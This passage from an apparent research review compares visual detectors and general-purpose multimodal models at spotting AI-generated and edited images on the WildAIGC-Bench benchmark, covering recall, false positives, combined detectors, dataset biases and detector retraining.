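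A correct verdict doesn't prove that a model used the relevant fact, so Bao and colleagues also graded the explanations. When they prompted Gemini-3.8-Flash to check a picture against its background knowledge, it flagged 80.5% of the edits. In 55.1% of cases, it also identified the altered person or object or the contradicted fact, but it stated the contradiction itself in only 37.2%.

A model can miss an edit because it is familiar with the picture. Bao and colleagues replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one in some famous photographs. When asked who was shown, Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of its answers. Even when it rejected the new face shown alone, it judged the full photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. All 21 models in that comparison gave better explanations when they received the event and date with a crop that removed the familiar composition. Supplying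 the event and date with the full picture did not produce this improvement.

#### Combining the two

Visual detectors and general-purpose models make partly different mistakes. All ten visual detectors missed 94 of the fabricated images, and Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of these. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini-3.8-Flash missed. Yu and colleagues also tested detectors in pairs, flagging an image if either detector did. Pairing a visual detector with a general-purpose model raised recall by a median of 9.4 points, but it also raised false positives by a median of 9.0 points. Only 35 of the 80 pairs had a higher balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

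A better rule might combine them more selectively, but it couldn't catch the images that almost everything misses. At least 75% of each group answered "real" on 96 of the fabricated images.

### Documented cases and press photographs

WildAIGC-Bench includes a fabricated image only if someone has documented how it was made. It leaves out edits that nobody noticed, so its recall figures don't measure the share of online fabrications that detectors would catch. Those figures could be too high or too low as estimates of that share, because fact-checkers may find clumsier fakes more easily but may also choose the ones that fooled many people.

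The fabricated images come from 162 websites, although five fact-checking sites supplied 276 of the images and Lead Stories alone supplied 131. The photographs are much more concentrated, with five news organisations supplying 565 of the 638. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the American network ABC News together supplied 378. Because some pages contributed many pictures, Yu and colleagues also calculated the results with each page weighted equally. Gemini-3.8-Flash still came first, with 76.6%, and PE-518 fell to 58.0%. This weighting corrects for large galleries but not for the small number of websites.

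The false-positive rates here are probably lower than they would be in other uses, because the photographs are all credited press pictures and none comes from a screenshot of a post. B-Free's false-positive rate was 27.8% on the falsely captioned photographs from X, compared with 3.1% here. In a manual check, about 8% of the falsely captioned photographs had wrong automatic labels, which can explain only part of the gap. The general-purpose models in that study, which were not the ones tested here, wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the same photographs.

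Detectors might do better if they trained on images like these. Pantsios and colleagues retrained RINE and another detector, SPAI, on WildFC together with images from 19 recent generators and matching photographs. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 72.5% to 80.5% for RINE and from 75.5% to 84.6% for SPAI. For RINE, adding only the new generators' images raised accuracy on those generators from 71.7% to 91.2%, but lowered accuracy on a social media collection from 81.5% to 79.0%. Adding only WildFC raised accuracy on the social media collection to 85.1%. The nine test sets don't include WildAIGC-Bench. A fair test on it would require first removing any images it shares with WildFC, since both draw on fact-checking articles.
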